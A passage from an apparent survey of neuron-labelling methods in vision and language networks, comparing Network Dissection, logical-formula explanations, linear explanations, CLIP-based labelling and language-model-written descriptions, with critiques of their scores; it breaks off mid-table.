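Measuring correlation properly requires judging whether the concept is present in every image in the probing dataset. Using human raters to do this for one label and 50,000 images costs about $600, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The raters in this study were also wrong about 23% of the time. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), explains why such errors are so harmful for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, and raters are wrong 23% of the time whether or not it is present. They would correctly mark 77 images as containing the concept and wrongly mark 2,277.

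To cut the cost, the researchers used an image–text model to estimate which images contained the concept. They mostly showed raters the images likely to affect the correlation most, based on this estimate and the unit's activation. They then weighted the answers to correct for the biased sample, a step missing from the half-strong, half-random samples. To account for errors, they combined three ratings per image with the model's estimate and the known error rate to estimate the probability that the concept was present. The study of 1,000 labels cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. It covered 100 units in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with labels from five methods.

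The best method, by Oikarinen and Weng, who also co-wrote the study, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. For comparison, "floor tile" has a correlation of 0.39 with the checkerboard unit if we treat the unit as either on or off. Real activations vary in strength, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. Oikarinen and Weng's method normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that it did best because it is the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two newer methods, in which language models write the descriptions, did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly and produce descriptions that are too specific.

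Network Dissection did not make it into the human study. In an automatic pre-test, its labels had an average correlation of 0.124 on the ResNet and 0.034 on the transformer, while the best method scored 0.241 and 0.297. Some of this gap may come from the Broden dataset, whose labels suit networks trained on scenes better than they suit these two.

A correlation of 0.2 shows that labels which look convincing next to a unit's top images usually predict little of what the unit does on other images, though it doesn't show what is wrong with a label.

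### Units that respond to an absence

The images that activate a unit most strongly can also lack the concept most important to its behaviour. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that encode an absence, where adding some concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and something that keeps its activation up when the concept is absent, such as another concept or a constant.

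In one experiment, a tiny network learned to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel. Every image also has 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, which don't help with the task. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. Because the image patches that activate this output most show only red and blue, a labeller would call it a red-and-blue detector and have no reason to consider green.

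When a concept suppresses a unit, the images that activate the unit most don't contain that concept, so examining them doesn't reveal it. Many networks also set negative values to zero, after which a suppressed unit looks the same as one that has detected nothing. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the inputs that give the lowest values before this step.

To see whether large image classifiers have such units, the researchers took the 100 images that most strongly activate each unit in a network's last layer before the output. They pasted a small patch from another image into a corner of each one and measured the unit's activation again. The table shows the average activations, which are on a different scale for each network.

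| Pasted patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One that activates the unit most | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| One that activates the unit least | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

Random patches lowered the activation slightly, and the least activating patches lowered it much more. The difference between the two was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. Earlier layers of ResNet-50 showed the same effect, though it was weaker in the middle of the network.

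Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This is true by their definition, but the definition is easy to meet. Units normally have both negative and positive weights, so something will lower almost any unit's activation, and a statistically significant effect can still be small. Hesse and colleagues also chose the patches because they gave the lowest activations. Their finding that the patches still lowered activations when pasted into quite different images is more informative.

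The effect on the network's answers is harder to measure. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the image's border. This changed the answer for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the patches could only lower activations, they changed the answer for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

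In ResNet-50, the suppressing patches often come from classes similar to the one the channel supports. For example, patches showing Leonbergers, a breed of dog, suppress a channel that helps recognise Border collies. Hesse and colleagues chose these examples by hand, and for two of the three channels they display, the full set of eight patches mixes several concepts.

A suppressing concept can show up as low precision, when images contain the labelled concept but something else in them keeps the unit inactive. To test a suspected concept, the labeller can paste patches of it into strongly activating images, using random patches as a control. This test is still needed when a logical formula for the unit includes NOT, because "NOT water" means only that the unit's active regions and the regions marked as water tend not to overlap. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts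 that followed NOT in these formulas, the activation fell no further than with random patches.

Researchers who overlook a network's use of a concept's absence may fail to correct a bias fully. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful sticking plaster next to it and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalises the network for treating the plaster as evidence that a lesion is benign. The corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when they had a plaster, because it had learned to treat a missing plaster as evidence of malignancy. Penalising this too raised the figure to 43%. On photographs without plasters, overall accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, matching a network trained on data without the bias.

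## Building explanations from combinations of listed concepts

Some of the units that Bau and colleagues displayed respond to pairs such as horses and dogs, which no single concept on their list covers. One remedy is to combine the listed concepts, which requires no new annotations. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) join Network Dissection's concepts, which they call atomic, with AND, OR and NOT. Like a single concept, a formula such as "horse OR dog" is either true or false at each pixel, so the program can compute its IoU with a unit's active region.

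### Searching through billions of formulas

The difficulty is the number of formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, count those that grow by one new concept at a time, as in ((A OR B) AND C). With |C| concepts and m operators, the number of formulas with exactly k concepts is

mᵏ⁻¹ × |C| × (|C| − 1) × … × (|C| − k + 1)

Combining 1,000 concepts with three operators (OR, AND, and AND NOT) gives about 3 million formulas of length two and 9 billion of length three. Some are duplicates, such as "cat OR dog" and "dog OR cat", but removing them doesn't make the number manageable.

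Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. The program scores every concept on its own and keeps the best few. It extends each of these with every other concept, using every operator, and again keeps the best few. It repeats this up to a maximum length, then returns the formula with the highest score. With 1,000 concepts, three operators and a beam of five (the number of formulas kept at each step), it scores 1,000 + 5 × 3 × 999 + 5 × 3 × 998, or about 31,000 formulas of up to three concepts, which is one in 290,000 of those possible. Mu and Andreas used a beam of ten and allowed up to ten concepts.

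Beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard a concept that scores poorly at first but would score well in combination. To find out how often this happens, La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that always finds the best formula of up to three concepts. For each unfinished formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach, and drops the formula if another is certain to score higher. On the Broden dataset, beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. But for the units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, and by even less in the other two networks. These small gains suggest that when a short formula fits a unit badly, a more thorough search will seldom find one that fits much better.

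A more serious problem is that formulas with the same score can give readers different impressions of a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, yet this formula seems to mean that the unit ignores them. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" gets the same score without giving that impression.

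### Unit 483

Mu and Andreas illustrate their method with unit 483, one of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. Their list has 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts and colours), and they count the unit as active where its activation is in the top 0.5%. The formula for this unit grows from "water" to "water OR river" to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

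A made-up example shows why the last step can raise the score. Suppose the unit is active on 400 pixels and "water OR river" covers 1,000, of which 180 are active. The IoU is 180/1,220, or 0.15. Suppose also that 300 of the 1,000 pixels are blue and only 15 of those are active. Excluding the blue pixels leaves an overlap of 165 pixels and a union of 935, so the IoU rises to 0.18.

Excluding pixels raises the IoU if the ratio of active to inactive pixels among them is lower than the current IoU, and adding pixels with OR raises it if their ratio is higher. The condition for adding pixels is easy to meet when the IoU is low. At an IoU of 0.059, the average for single concepts in this layer, a new concept helps if more than about one in 18 of the pixels it adds is active.

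Mu and Andreas also tested whether a formula could predict mistakes. One unit that responds to water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's answer changed to "grotto", and so did the answers of other networks. This fits the formula, but recolouring a picture affects many units at once, so it doesn't show that blue suppresses this unit. Pasting blue patches into images that strongly activate the unit, as Hesse and colleagues did with other concepts, would test this directly.

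### What the longer formulas contained

As the maximum formula length rose from one concept to ten, the average IoU in this layer rose from 0.059 to 0.099, and longer formulas hardly improved it. For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula, which joins eight kinds of sports ground with OR and then excludes football fields and railings, has an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

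Mu and Andreas manually sorted the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units into kinds. The examples here are shorter formulas of the same kinds.

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related meanings | 50 (39%) | sink OR toilet OR bathtub |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated meanings | 28 (22%) | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a listed concept | 10 (8%) | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
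| At least some unrelated things | 40 (31%) | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

They count the first three groups, 69% of the sample, as meaningful combinations and the remaining 31% as polysemantic. The 28 units in the second row, roughly a fifth of the sample, are the most relevant to the problem of missing concepts. Their formulas listed examples of something that people could recognise but the program had no label for. Cradles, buses and fire escapes, for example, all have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails.

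The figure is rough, because it depends on whether the person reading the formula notices the rails. Someone who missed them would move the unit to the last row, and someone with a sharper eye might move others out of it. (Researchers disagree about how many polysemantic neurons are really mixtures.)

The score doesn't distinguish these groups. Unit 7's label goes from "vineyard" to "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" and then to a longer formula, and its IoU rises from 0.057 to 0.133. For unit 21, the one with bookcases and fire stations, IoU rises from 0.063 to 0.116. A formula can even hide a concept that *is* on the list. Unit 32 responds to red things, and its best single label is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. With three concepts allowed, the program replaces "red" with "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which scores 0.058.

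### Shortcuts in a language model

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the listed concepts were the presence of a particular word or part of speech in one of the sentences. Others were based on how many words the two sentences share. Mu and Andreas also added an operator, NEIGHBORS, which covered the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

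Many units followed crude shortcuts. One is active when "nobody" appears in the hypothesis, and pushes the network towards "contradiction". Given a premise about three women preparing a meal and the hypothesis that the ladies are cooking, the network correctly answered "entailment". To exploit the shortcut, Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network then answered "contradiction", although the premise doesn't settle whether anyone else is cooking.

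In the scene classifier, units with a higher IoU tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, the correlation was −0.60. Its concepts were so simple that a unit they described well was probably relying on a shortcut. We therefore can't tell whether a unit is doing something sensible just from how well a listed concept fits it.

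A high IoU can also be uninformative. One of the language network's units has an IoU of 0.586, higher than any other example that Mu and Andreas discuss, yet they call its role unclear. Most sentence pairs satisfy its formula, which requires a noun in the premise and none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the hypothesis. In this network they counted a unit as active whenever its activation was above zero, so some units are active very often. If a unit is active on half of all inputs, a label that applies to every input has an IoU of 0.5.

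### How much a higher score is worth

A longer formula can also score higher by chance. The shuffled unit from the previous section covers 100 of 10,000 images, as does each of the 1,825 concepts. The unit's best single match scores about 0.03. About six concepts share five or more images with the unit by chance. An OR of three of these scores about 0.04, roughly Network Dissection's cut-off. An OR of all six scores 30/670, or 0.045, which is about half again as high as the best single match, although the unit is unrelated to any of the concepts. On 10,000 new images, the same six-concept formula would share only about six images with the unit and score below 0.01.

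Mu and Andreas report an average rise of 68%, but they report no test on new images and no comparison with shuffled units, so it is unclear how much of the rise is real. Formulas like the one for unit 106 are clearly not luck, since concepts picked at random would not all be sports grounds. The doubtful formulas are those that combine rare and unrelated scenes. With no limit on length or form, a formula could describe each activating image with its own combination of concepts and join the descriptions with OR. Such a formula would fit almost any unit but do little more than list the images.

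The gain also looks smaller when precision and recall are considered separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on a ResNet-18. The average IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but recall rose only from 14% to 15% and precision from 15% to 18%. Even for the strongest activations, the typical formula left about 85% of the active area uncovered.

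*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposes using what amounts to precision to decide when to stop adding concepts. This rule is stricter than IoU because adding a concept with OR raises precision only if the unit is active on a larger share of the new pixels than of those the formula already covers. It would stop many chains of loosely related concepts early, though precision alone also favours labels that are too narrow.

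### Formulas for weaker activations

These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering method and search for a separate formula of up to three concepts in each range. Five searches would normally take five times as long as one. They avoid this by estimating an upper limit on each formula's IoU from the sizes and positions of the annotated areas. The program then scores only about 130 formulas per search, instead of some 40,000.

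In the lower ranges, many units got nearly the same formula, typically a few common colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, whose units have learned nothing, and found formulas of this kind in every range. They therefore treat them as default labels, the answers that the search falls back on when activations follow no listed concept. The results for the trained ResNet-18 were:

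| Range of activations | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative formulas have the highest scores, probably because weak activations and common colours both cover large parts of most images. A region that covers a third of all pixels and an unrelated label that covers half of them would have an IoU of 0.25 by chance. Scores from different activation ranges are therefore not comparable, and a cut-off of 0.04 can't separate real matches from chance overlap in the weakest range.

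A default label doesn't show that the activations are useless. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the weakest range of activations, 9.7% of the network's predictions changed, compared with 12% to 14% for each of the other ranges. The weak activations may be noise that happens to affect the output, or they may respond to something that isn't on the list.

In the activation ranges above those with default labels, some units become more specific as the activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units respond to different things in different ranges, like unit 368, whose formulas involve windmills, closets and amusement parks. Over all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic. They warn that this judgement is subjective, and with up to 15 concepts per unit, there are many more chances for one to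 seem unrelated to the rest.

### Weighted sums instead of formulas

Oikarinen and Weng object that 15 concepts joined by logical operators are hard to understand, and that turning activations into on and off throws information away. Their Linear Explanations describe a unit's activation on an image x as a weighted sum, such as

w₁ × P(dog | x) + w₂ × P(pet | x)

where P is the probability that the concept is present. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that compares images with text.

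The program finds the weights by regression. It first fits a weighted sum of all the listed concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short explanation from the concepts with the largest weights, repeatedly adding the one that most improves the correlation with the real activations. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the next one would raise the correlation by less than 0.02. On a ResNet-50, explanations average between four and five concepts.

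To guard against chance matches, Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the probing images, use 10% to decide which concepts to add, and report the score on the remaining 20%. In the last group of layers of the ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and real activations on these unseen images was 0.377, compared with 0.124 for Network Dissection. On a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, it was 0.437 compared with 0.204.

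Some of this advantage comes from the test, in which a second SigLIP model judged which concepts were present in the unseen images. That model may share the first one's biases. With a model from a different family as the judge, the ResNet-50 score fell to 0.296, still well above Network Dissection's 0.100.

Combining concepts accounts for only part of the rest of the gain. In the pre-test for *Beyond Top Activations*, the same method reached 0.241 with only one concept per unit. Fitting the whole range of activations therefore accounts for a large part of the gain, and the additional concepts add roughly another 0.14.

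Even so, a correlation of 0.377 corresponds to only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. On a scale where always using the channel's average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, Linear Explanations scored 0.073 and Network Dissection 0.017. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation.

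A weighted sum also can't express AND. If a unit responds only to white cats, a sum of "white" and "cat" still predicts some activation for white cars and black cats. A logical formula suits such a unit better, while a sum is better for a unit that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another.

### Which gaps a combination can fill

Combining concepts can recover the true explanation in one of the five cases where it is missing from the list. In this case, the true explanation is a combination of listed concepts, such as "either white cats or dogs of any colour", so a search can find it and a test on new images can confirm it.

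When a unit responds to several unrelated things, a combination can name more than one of them, but it doesn't separate them and can't show that they are unrelated. Oikarinen and Weng found a unit in a vision transformer that responds to military ships and aircraft and to bald eagles. These may be separate triggers, or the unit may respond to something like American national symbols.

If an ordinary concept is missing from the list, combining listed concepts tends to hide the gap. The checkerboard unit was labelled "floor tile", with an IoU of 0.25. Suppose the list also has "chessboard", which applies to 25 further images that all activate the unit, and "racing flag", which applies to 20 more, 15 of which activate it. Then "floor tile OR chessboard OR racing flag" has an IoU of 80/165, or 0.48. This score is nearly double the original and would probably hold up on new images, because the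 association is real. But "checkerboard" is still missing from the list, and the higher score gives the labeller less reason to look for it.

To find out, the labeller can try an input that has the suspected common property but none of the concepts in the formula, such as a chequered shirt for this unit or the bars of a prison cell for the one that seems to respond to vertical rails. If the unit activates, the concepts in the formula were only examples of that property. But the labeller has to guess the property first, which may be difficult for an unnamed feature and is impossible for an alien one, so it is easy to mistake a unit of either kind for a mixture of unrelated things.

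## Adding concepts to the list

If a unit responds to checkerboards and the list has no word for them, the obvious remedy is to add one. With a dataset like Broden, someone would then have to mark the checkerboards in every image. Models trained on images paired with text make this unnecessary. They can estimate how well almost any written phrase fits an image, so adding a concept only requires typing it.

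### Scoring a unit against any list of words

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for texts. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so the inner product of an image vector and a text vector measures how well the text fits the image. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses these inner products in place of human labels. The method has three steps.

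1. CLIP computes the inner product of every probing image with every word on the list, by default the 20,000 commonest English words.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under study and records the unit's average activation on each.
3. It returns the word whose CLIP values best match the unit's activations.

The score in the third step, for a word t and a unit k, is

score(t, k) = log p(t | Bₖ) − λ log p(t)

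Here Bₖ is the set of images that activate the unit most strongly, and p(t | Bₖ) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that t describes all of them. The second term, p(t), is the average of this probability over all units in the layer. It penalises words that would fit almost any unit, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Using a list of the 1,000 class names, the program found the exact class for 95% of an image classifier's output units with this score, compared with 16% with plain cosine similarity. The gap is probably because cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. But the better score doesn't take into account any images outside the top 100.

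The method can name a concept that appears in none of the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng tested it with a collection that contains no birds, and it still found the right species for 22 of the 59 output units that detect birds. It identified two heron units from their responses to pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A method based on IoU cannot do this because a concept that is absent from the images always scores 0.

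### How much a longer list helps

Output units are also useful for testing the list, because their correct labels are known. Oikarinen and Weng changed the list while keeping the units, images and score the same. They measured how close in meaning the chosen words were to the true class names, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| List | Similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
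| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

Expanding the list from 3,000 words to 20,000 helped far less than using the 1,000 correct names. Many of the classes are breeds and species with names like "sea lion", which a list of single words can't contain. The last row makes the method look slightly better than it is, because every name on that list is the right answer for some unit. Still, most of the errors in the other rows must come from the lists, since nothing else changed.

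### Wrong labels despite 20,000 words

Adding words to the list doesn't fix every labelling error, because the program can choose the wrong word even when a better one is available. One unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 probably detects stripes, but CLIP-Dissect labelled it "zebra". "Stripes" was on the list, since the program gave that label to a unit in another network. A second unit was labelled "underwater" when "blue" would have been closer. CLIP-Dissect compares whole images and doesn't use where in the image the unit is active, so it has trouble separating a pattern from the objects that usually carry it. It also completely missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

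Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators compare the labels of 500 randomly chosen units with the ten images that activated each unit most strongly. The labels fitted 65.5% of the time, counting "maybe" as half, and fitted worst in the middle layers. In a larger study, crowdworkers gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for words picked at random.

Oikarinen and Weng used the evaluators' ratings to set a cut-off for the similarity score and concluded that 20–30% of units have no simple explanation. This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because labels below the cut-off still got an average rating of 0.53, and a unit with a simple explanation would also fall below it if the list lacked a word for that explanation.

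*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested the labels without human raters. An image generator drew each label, and the unit's activations on these pictures were compared with its activations on ordinary photographs. The main score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. CLIP-Dissect's average score ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across six networks. INVERT, a method that can choose only among the labels that come with the dataset, did better on four of the six, but it has an advantage because it uses the same kind of score to search for labels. All methods did worse in earlier layers. The test also can't detect labels that are too narrow, so "chessboard" would get a nearly perfect score for the checkerboard unit.

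### Masks for any concept

To compute an IoU or search for a logical formula, a program needs each concept's location in the image. La Rosa and Gilpin get these locations from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which outlines whatever a user names.

1. The user writes a concept list and divides it into subsets, such as objects, colours and parts.
2. For each subset, the segmentation model assigns every pixel of every probing image to the concept in that subset that fits it best. The resulting outlines, or masks, replace the human annotations.
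3. The program uses beam search to find a formula of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges.

The subsets are necessary because the segmentation model assigns each pixel only one concept per subset. If "animal" and "cat" were in the same subset, each pixel of a cat could be labelled as only one of them. The problem of the missing label also arises during segmentation. If a subset has no suitable concept for an object, the model still assigns the object's pixels to one of the concepts, which makes that concept's mask less accurate. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend adding catch-all concepts such as "background" and "other", although not every segmentation model handles these well. Memory is another limit, because the model needs a separate map of scores for each concept in a subset. A list of 10,000 words, which CLIP-Dissect handles easily, is too long in practice.

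On a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, with the concepts of ADE20K, replacing human masks with generated ones lowered the average IoU from 0.219 to 0.212 for the weakest activations and raised it from 0.070 to 0.079 for the strongest. Since each method is scored against its own masks, these numbers don't show which masks are more accurate.

### Repairing the list for one unit

Generated masks make it practical to change the list after seeing a label. La Rosa and Gilpin demonstrate this on neuron 1 of the scene classifier. Its label was an ADE20K concept called "trade name" or "brand name", with an IoU of 0.093.

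To check a concept in a formula, the user looks at two sets of images. In the first, the formula holds, the concept is present and the unit is active, which shows what the concept contributes. In the second, the unit is active but the rest of the formula doesn't hold, which shows what the label would leave unexplained without the concept. If the highlighted areas differ in content between the two sets, the concept is probably standing in for another one. Neuron 1 seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, where brand names are common, and ADE20K has no label for either.

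The user then adds the missing concepts, uses the segmentation model to redo the masks for that subset, and runs the search again. For neuron 1, the new explanation included the added concepts and had a higher IoU.

The user edits only the list of concepts, not the label. If someone suggests "bakery" for a unit that doesn't respond to bakeries, the segmentation model will still outline bakeries, but formulas containing "bakery" will score lower than the existing formula, so the search will drop them. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the explanation stays faithful to the unit whatever the user suggests.

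This goes too far, because a wrong suggestion can still raise the score. At an IoU of 0.093, joining a concept to the formula with OR raises the score if the unit is active on more than about one in twelve of the pixels the concept adds. "Mannequin" might well meet that condition, since mannequins stand in shop windows, and a user who had thought of it first might have stopped looking. A concept that raises the score still has to beat the other candidates, but the right concept may not be among them.

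The scores before and after a repair also come from slightly different masks, because adding a concept can change which pixels the segmentation model assigns to the others in the subset, even unrelated ones. La Rosa and Gilpin saw only small effects in their experiments, mostly in the concepts that follow NOT, but they expect larger shifts when the added concept fills a big gap. It would be safer to score both formulas with the new masks, on images that the user hasn't looked at.

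### A bird classifier and the wrong images

The method is meant for networks whose subject no annotated dataset covers. La Rosa and Gilpin took a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species and labelled its 2,048 units in three ways. The first used ADE20K, with its human annotations of rooms, streets and landscapes. The second used bird photographs and a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary of everyday things. The third used the same photographs and the open-vocabulary model, with a list of species, colours, body parts, shapes and patterns. The wording of this list mattered, and "bird's wing" gave better masks than "wing". For the strongest activations, the averages were:

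| Source of the masks | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ADE20K images) | 0.052 | 10% | 14% |
| Fixed-vocabulary model | 0.029 | 3% | 67% |
| Open-vocabulary model | 0.077 | 13% | 19% |

The network learned from photographs of birds, but with ADE20K some of its units got labels such as "car", with an IoU of 0.22, and "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, which is more than six times the average for this dataset. Something about pool tables may really activate the second unit, but the label doesn't explain the unit's role in telling bird species apart. A high score therefore doesn't rule out that both the list of concepts and the images are wrong.

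The fixed-vocabulary model failed in the opposite way. Its labels were mostly "bird" or "animal", which cover most of the active area in a bird photograph but also a lot of inactive area.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate explanations of the strongest activations, and excluded three who finished implausibly fast. The raters saw the regions where a unit was active. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), they judged how many of the concepts in the unit's explanation appeared there, had the right level of detail, and were relevant to the network's task.

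| Network and masks | Present | Right detail | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human (ADE20K images) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The largest difference is in relevance for the bird classifier, but it reflects the lists more than the labels, because almost any concept from a list of bird features will look relevant to recognising birds, even if the unit responds to something else. The fixed-vocabulary labels got the highest rating for presence because "bird" is nearly always true of a bird photograph. Raters also accepted "bird" as detailed enough when the unit was active only on heads or wings. Each method's labels belonged to different units, and no rater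 saw two labels for the same unit, so the study can't show which label people would prefer.

### Where human and generated masks lead to different labels

For the scene classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin compared the labels from human and generated masks concept by concept, ignoring concepts that follow NOT. The two sets shared 86% of their concepts for the weakest activations but only 56% for the strongest. The 86% overlap is not much of a success, because many labels for weak activations are default labels.

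For the strongest activations, some differences were segmentation errors that are easy to spot in the images, such as upright storage tanks outlined as arcade machines. More often, the two labels were related. For example, one unit was labelled "CD player" using the human masks and "video player" using the generated ones. To sort such cases, the researchers looked for a useful broader term in WordNet that covers both concepts. If there was none, they measured how often the two concepts appear together in the images that activate the unit.

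| Relation between the differing concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a useful broader term | 4% |
| Together in more than 75% of images | 8% |
| Together in more than 50% | 17% |
| Seldom or never together | 19% |

The shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% on which the labels differ. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows to differences in the level of detail, as with "mountain" and "hill". They attribute the other two rows, which make up 36% of all concepts, to the list. In their view, the list lacks what the unit responds to, so each search returns a different substitute.

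This would make missing concepts very common, but the figure could be too high or too low. If a unit has two unrelated triggers, each search may return a different one even though both are on the list. But because both searches used the same list, they can also return the same wrong label, as they did with "trade name" for neuron 1, and the comparison then counts the unit as a success.

### Patterns, and concepts that nobody proposes

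Some of the units on which the searches disagreed respond to visual patterns, and adding the missing word to the list may not be enough to label them correctly. Developers usually train open-vocabulary segmentation models with fixed phrases such as "a photo of a ...", which suit cats and trees better than stripes or checks. When La Rosa and Gilpin tried other phrases, the masks got worse. So a user who correctly guesses "chequered" may get poor masks for it, and the search will then drop the right concept. CLIP also has gaps, and Oikarinen and Weng expect their method, which uses it, to struggle with specialised material such as astronomical images.

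Someone also has to think of the concept. The repair of neuron 1 worked because a person looked at the images and recognised shop windows. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new concepts based on how earlier ones scored. For one unit, it moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. On average, 25% of the concepts it found were missing from the predefined lists, and in one setting 44% were. The procedure favours concepts whose generated pictures activate the unit most strongly, and it can find only concepts that a language model can put into words and an image generator can draw.

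## Having a language model describe the unit

A language model can also write the label without a concept list. It reads inputs that activate the unit and describes what they have in common. Most versions of this method have four steps.

1. A program runs many inputs through the network, keeps those that activate the unit most, and marks the words or image regions where the unit is active.
2. A language model, called the explainer, reads these examples and writes a description.
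3. Another model, which sees only the description, predicts how the unit responds to other inputs. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.
4. The program keeps the best of several descriptions, or the explainer revises its description and the test starts again.

### From MILAN to 458,752 neurons

Hernandez and colleagues did this for image networks in 2022 with MILAN. They trained a captioning model on image regions that people had annotated, and scored its phrases much as CLIP-Dissect scores words. Hoang, Vu and Thai point out in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) that using MILAN in a new field requires collecting such annotations again.

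In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to text, with a general-purpose model as the explainer. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model, along with the activation on every token (a word or a piece of one), and GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron. To test the description, GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on every token of other passages from the description alone, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. A low score could mean that the description was wrong, that GPT-4 couldn't apply a correct description, or that the neuron had no short description.

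In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce improved the method and described all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MLP layers process each token separately. They took their passages from chat conversations and web text. These neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron has two descriptions, one for each sign. For one neuron, the highest activations came from passages about the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and the lowest from passages about Portland and Puget Sound, on the west coast.

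The explainer read 10 to 20 passages at a time and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A smaller model, trained to simulate neurons, scored each candidate on 20 new passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The top passages for one neuron included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, a Russian sentence and an Italian sentence about black holes. Five of the candidates for this neuron, in shortened form, were:

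| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or official terms | 0.01 |
| Delimited, context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability and reliability | 0.08 |
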